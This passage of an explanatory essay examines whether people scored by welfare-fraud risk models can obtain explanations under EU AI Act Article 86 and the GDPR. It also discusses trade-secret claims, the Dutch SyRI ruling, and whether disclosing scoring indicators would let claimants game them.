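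Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions that the GDPR right doesn't cover. It applies when an organisation makes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk AI system (text reproduced in RGPD's *Article 86*). The decision doesn't have to be fully automated, so an office can't avoid the article by having a caseworker read the score before stopping someone's benefit. The person affected can ask the organisation for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

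An explanation under Article 86 could fill the gap that Huang and Grote identified, since no drawing of a tree can show how the caseworker interpreted the score. The organisation might tell the claimant that the program scored them at 0.55, that the caseworker also considered an unexplained bank deposit, and that the deposit was the deciding factor. The claimant would then know not to spend the whole appeal arguing about missed appointments. The article does not mention decision paths or counterfactual explanations, so organisations have some freedom in how they explain the system's part.

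The right applies only to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses (Annex III), excluding those for critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to assess whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or reclaim them. An office might argue that a score used only to choose whom to interview does none of these things.

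The Act also covers only AI systems, which it defines partly by their ability to infer how to produce an output. The example tree should qualify because software learned it from past cases, but a list of points that officials wrote by hand might not, even if the list were secret.

EU or national law can make further exceptions to Article 86, which applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because it is secondary to the GDPR right and covers only high-risk systems. But it may be more valuable than this suggests to people whose cases involve a caseworker, since the GDPR right is least likely to cover them.

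As of December 2026, Article 86 formally applies, but it is uncertain whether anyone can rely on it yet. The AI Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. Shortly before then, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed some rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* delays three sections of the Act's third chapter until 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. Article 86 is in the ninth chapter (European Commission, *Article 86*) and was not postponed.

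But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. An office could therefore argue that no benefit-scoring system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027. A claimant could answer that lawmakers postponed specific sections and did not include Article 86. The delay also has little to do with explanations. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), only one of the harmonised standards had been published when the timeline was updated in October 2026, but an office doesn't need a technical standard to explain a decision in a letter. The claimant's argument seems reasonable, but the question appears unsettled.

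People scored by older systems may have to wait longer. The Act allows a grace period for systems already in use, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives August 2030 as the deadline for those intended for public authorities. A significant change to a system's design can end the grace period early. It isn't clear whether retraining a model every year, as Rotterdam did, would count as such a change. The new model might contain different questions, but a developer could say its design was the same. The GDPR right applies in the meantime, though only to automated decisions.

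### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that it couldn't say more without revealing a trade secret. Austrian law, as a rule, excluded access whenever it would compromise a business secret. The Court of Justice held that EU law does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see.

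Under this procedure, a judge at least sees the information, which the Hague court never did. The person scored must still trust someone else's reading of the model, and the procedure works only if the authority or court has the expertise to check the model.

A public body will often have a weak claim to a trade secret, since the legal definition covers only information that has commercial value because it is secret. A council that built a tree to score its own claimants has no competitors to hide it from, but a consultancy that sells the same model to twenty councils has a stronger claim.

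Explaining individual results can also reveal less of the model than publishing it would, especially when the model is large. The longer notice above contains four of the example tree's five leaf scores, so a claimant could reconstruct most of the tree from that letter alone. But three statements about a 500-tree model would reveal very little of it.

### Would people game a disclosed rule?

The State said it kept SyRI secret because citizens could adjust their conduct if they knew the indicators. Human Rights Watch (2020) reports that the court was not persuaded that the authorities had to hide how the model worked. The judgment is a little narrower than that, because the court recorded the State's reason and found the safeguards inadequate but did not examine how much disclosure would lead people to game the system.

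The worry is sometimes justified. In an earlier Dutch project called Waterproof, officials compared water companies' consumption figures with the living situations declared by welfare recipients in 65 municipalities. Someone who falsely claimed to live in an empty flat could evade this check by running the taps, but only if they knew about it.

Other indicators are much harder to exploit. Suppose a dishonest claimant aged 30 receives the longer notice. The claimant can't become younger or undo the missed appointments. They could attend future appointments, but the office wants them to do that. They could also game the score by reporting a false move, which would reset the days at the address and lower the score from 0.55 to 0.40. The office could deal with this by asking for a tenancy agreement.

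Falsely reporting a move works because a person's address is only correlated with past fraud. If an indicator detects the violation itself, such as an undeclared bank account, a person can avoid it only by declaring the account or hiding it better. A rule that anyone can defeat by reporting a false address probably did not measure dishonesty very well. Fear of gaming is therefore a reason to look for better indicators as well as a reason for secrecy.

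The Hague court also recalled that a law interfering with private life must be clear enough for people to regulate their conduct by it. This partly answers the State, because it means that one purpose of publishing the rules is to let people adjust their conduct. But the requirement applies to the legislation, not necessarily to every indicator in a model, and the court did not decide whether the SyRI legislation met it.

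The GDPR allows legislation to restrict the right to an explanation for certain public purposes, provided the restriction is necessary and proportionate and respects the essence of the right. If a government wants to keep some details secret, a law might, for example, let an office withhold the exact level of water use that triggers a check but require it to tell people that it looks at water use. Withholding everything, as the State did with SyRI, would be much harder to defend.

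An office can also protect itself by choosing some of its investigations at random. A person who has learned to keep a low score would still face the same chance of random selection as everyone else. The results would also show whether people were gaming the score. If violations became more common among low-scoring people in the random sample after the office started sending fuller notices, the office would have some evidence for keeping particular details secret.
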